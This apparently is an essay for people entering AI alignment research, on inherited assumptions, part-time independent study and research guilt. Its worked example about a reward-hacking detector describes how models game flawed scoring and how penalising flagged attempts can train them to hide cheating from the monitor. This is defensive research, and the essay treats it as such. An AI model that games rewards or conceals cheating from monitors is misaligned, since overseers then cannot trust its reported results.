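Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to assume that they already rely on other people's opinions about many important questions, and to find out where they do. They should start with the assumptions that determine what they work on, because people can build years of research on one of these before they question it. He warns against choosing the easiest assumption to attack. "Alignment to what?" is a real question, but people often ask it to avoid hearing what somebody else has learned. He also advises drawing broad conclusions from failure, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute them.

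Training can itself pass on assumptions. Wentworth has had participants practise imagining how he or Yudkowsky would criticise an idea. In a discussion of *Most people start with the same few bad ideas*, a commenter suspected that alignment research was worse off because too many people had learned to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that he used imaginary advisers to help people keep his views separate from their own. One participant would respond to his objections by saying that their imaginary Wentworth had already raised them, and the participant evidently still disagreed.

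Benson-Tilsen has told about ten people to make time for independent thought by getting some sort of job and spending five hours a week on alignment research from scratch. He advised them to write about it and to do more if they make progress. He doesn't know whether this has worked for anyone. It may have worked for some people who later joined MIRI, including him, but at least some of them had jobs unrelated to AI safety. He guesses people usually adopt the opinions that go with their job, or lose the energy for serious inquiry. He finds he can pursue only one serious inquiry at a time. He says the obvious alternative is to pay newcomers to investigate for one to four years, which is expensive for everyone.

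Five hours a week is at most 260 hours a year, or six and a half 40-hour weeks. That is enough to break several proposals and question a few assumptions, but probably not to build a new theory. The hours may be more useful for deciding what to do with the rest of the week, which is how Hamming used his Friday afternoons. Researchers can also use them to check whether their work has become too concrete or too abstract. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes these as opposite errors, since very concrete findings may not apply to AGI in time, and very abstract ones may not connect with practice in time. The right balance depends on what a researcher thinks is dangerous about AI.

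### A worked example: a tool that detects reward hacking

Suppose an engineer is building a tool to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The tool reads records of a model's training attempts and flags those that look like cheating. The engineer wants to know whether the tool could help with anything beyond the next training run.

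The engineer chooses an outcome in which AI systems can do research honestly even when nobody can check it, then works backwards to find the steps. The table lists them in the order they would happen. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The tool finds cheating that existing checks miss | 0.8 |
| The people who write training tasks use its reports to repair them | 0.6 |
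| Models trained on the repaired tasks also cheat less on new tasks | 0.7 |
| The tool still works on more capable models that hide their cheating | 0.3 |
| Less cheating in training makes those models honest on work that nobody can check | 0.5 |

The chance that every step succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 5%. Raising the weakest step from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase this to 6.7%, while raising the first step from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it only to 5.7%. The engineer should therefore work on concealed cheating if progress there is about as easy as making the tool more accurate on today's models. If the later steps fail, the tool could still improve current models, but the engineer shouldn't present that as progress on the hard part.

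Next, the engineer should name a user, here the person who maintains the coding tasks for a company's next training run, and ask what that person would do with a report. Repairing the faulty task would be a good response. Subtracting points whenever the tool flags an attempt would be worse, because training would then reward the model for cheating in ways the tool misses.

As Builder, the engineer could propose keeping the tool out of the reward and using it only to find faulty tasks. As Breaker, the engineer might notice that a company that keeps the trained model with the fewest flags would still be selecting for concealment, only more slowly. The engineer could then propose having people read a random sample of attempts as a separate check, and never using the results to choose between models.

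The engineer can test the weakest step on a small scale by training two small models on the same faulty tasks and penalising only one of them when the tool flags cheating. People then read samples from both. If they find equal amounts of cheating in both models but the tool finds less in the penalised one, the penalty has trained that model to cheat in ways the tool misses.

Benson-Tilsen's questions also point to another problem, which is that the tool can recognise cheating only if it can identify what the task-setter wanted. Cheating is easy to recognise when a program simply contains the expected answer. On an open-ended research task, deciding whether the model cheated may be as hard as judging the research itself, in which case the tool would not have removed the original difficulty. The engineer could measure how serious this is by choosing tasks whose answers people know, hiding the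 answers from the tool and recording how its accuracy changes as the tasks get harder. Theorists and designers of other oversight methods could use that result even if nobody adopted the tool.

Good results on today's models would not show that the hard part of alignment is solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still expresses strong worry about future ones.

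Before starting, the engineer also writes down what would end the project. Suppose people read 200 attempts and find cheating in 40, and an ordinary language model asked to look for cheating catches 30 of them. The engineer might decide to stop unless the tool catches at least 36 without more false alarms. The engineer might also stop if the tool does no better than the ordinary model on the next generation of AI systems, or if three months of reports haven't led anyone to change a task. If the tool fails and the engineer wants to continue because it is good practice, that is a new project and needs its own test.

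### Separating guilt from evidence

A researcher can do all this and still feel guilty about not working on the hard part. Benson-Tilsen thinks many people should decline to work on it. Those who take it on are less likely to get funding, positions, mentors and collaborators. He wants people to know this so that they won't feel too bad about saying no, and he advises those who say yes to keep a way out. He thinks it is much better to admit "I don't want to pay that really high price" than to take a loosely related job and pretend that it addresses the hard part. He says pretending is unhealthy and misleads everyone else.

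His advice is useful even to people who disagree with him about what counts as alignment research. The engineer can say openly that the tool detects cheating in current models but has not yet been shown to work on models that hide it. Colleagues and funders can then see that somebody still needs to work on detecting hidden cheating.

One commenter on Shlegeris's draft could bear to think about honest language models, but not about choosing goals for the whole universe. Someone replied by asking whether the distress came from the difficulty of the problem or from responsibility for a decision that would affect everyone. Working out how to follow an AI system's thoughts, for example, is very difficult but doesn't require anyone to choose the future of the universe. So someone who fears the responsibility may be able to work on more of the hard part than they expect.

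Other people describe more ordinary stress and self-doubt. One forum user had received feedback suggesting they weren't cut out for "top level" alignment research. They were still making progress in understanding the problem, but more slowly than others. Another user replied that they felt the same. A third urged anyone cramming alignment research because of stress to stop and look for useful work further from the front line, but admitted this advice could be badly wrong. We can't tell from these accounts how common such feelings are.

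Guilt is weak evidence that a project is useless, because people on useful projects feel it too. Suppose 90% of people on useless projects feel guilty, and so do 80% of people on useful ones. A researcher who thinks their project has a 50% chance of being useless should raise that estimate only to 53% if they feel guilty. Now suppose 80% of useless projects would fail a particular test, compared with 20% of useful ones. Failing that test should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test chosen beforehand deserves more weight than feelings of guilt.

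A researcher who feels guilty about their project may find it helpful to turn the guilt into a claim that somebody could check. The person who maintains the training tasks may know whether "Nobody will ever use this" is true. The researcher can check "I should be doing something harder" by comparing the project with a specific alternative they could actually do. If no such claim comes to mind, the cause may be exhaustion or fear about AI itself, and changing projects may not help with either.

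Benson-Tilsen thinks people who are getting nowhere on the hard part can usually tell fairly soon. He also says the work may take perseverance, and he has no clear answer to the conflict between the two. Setting a date to review the project makes the decision easier to live with, because the researcher doesn't have to reconsider it every time the guilt returns.
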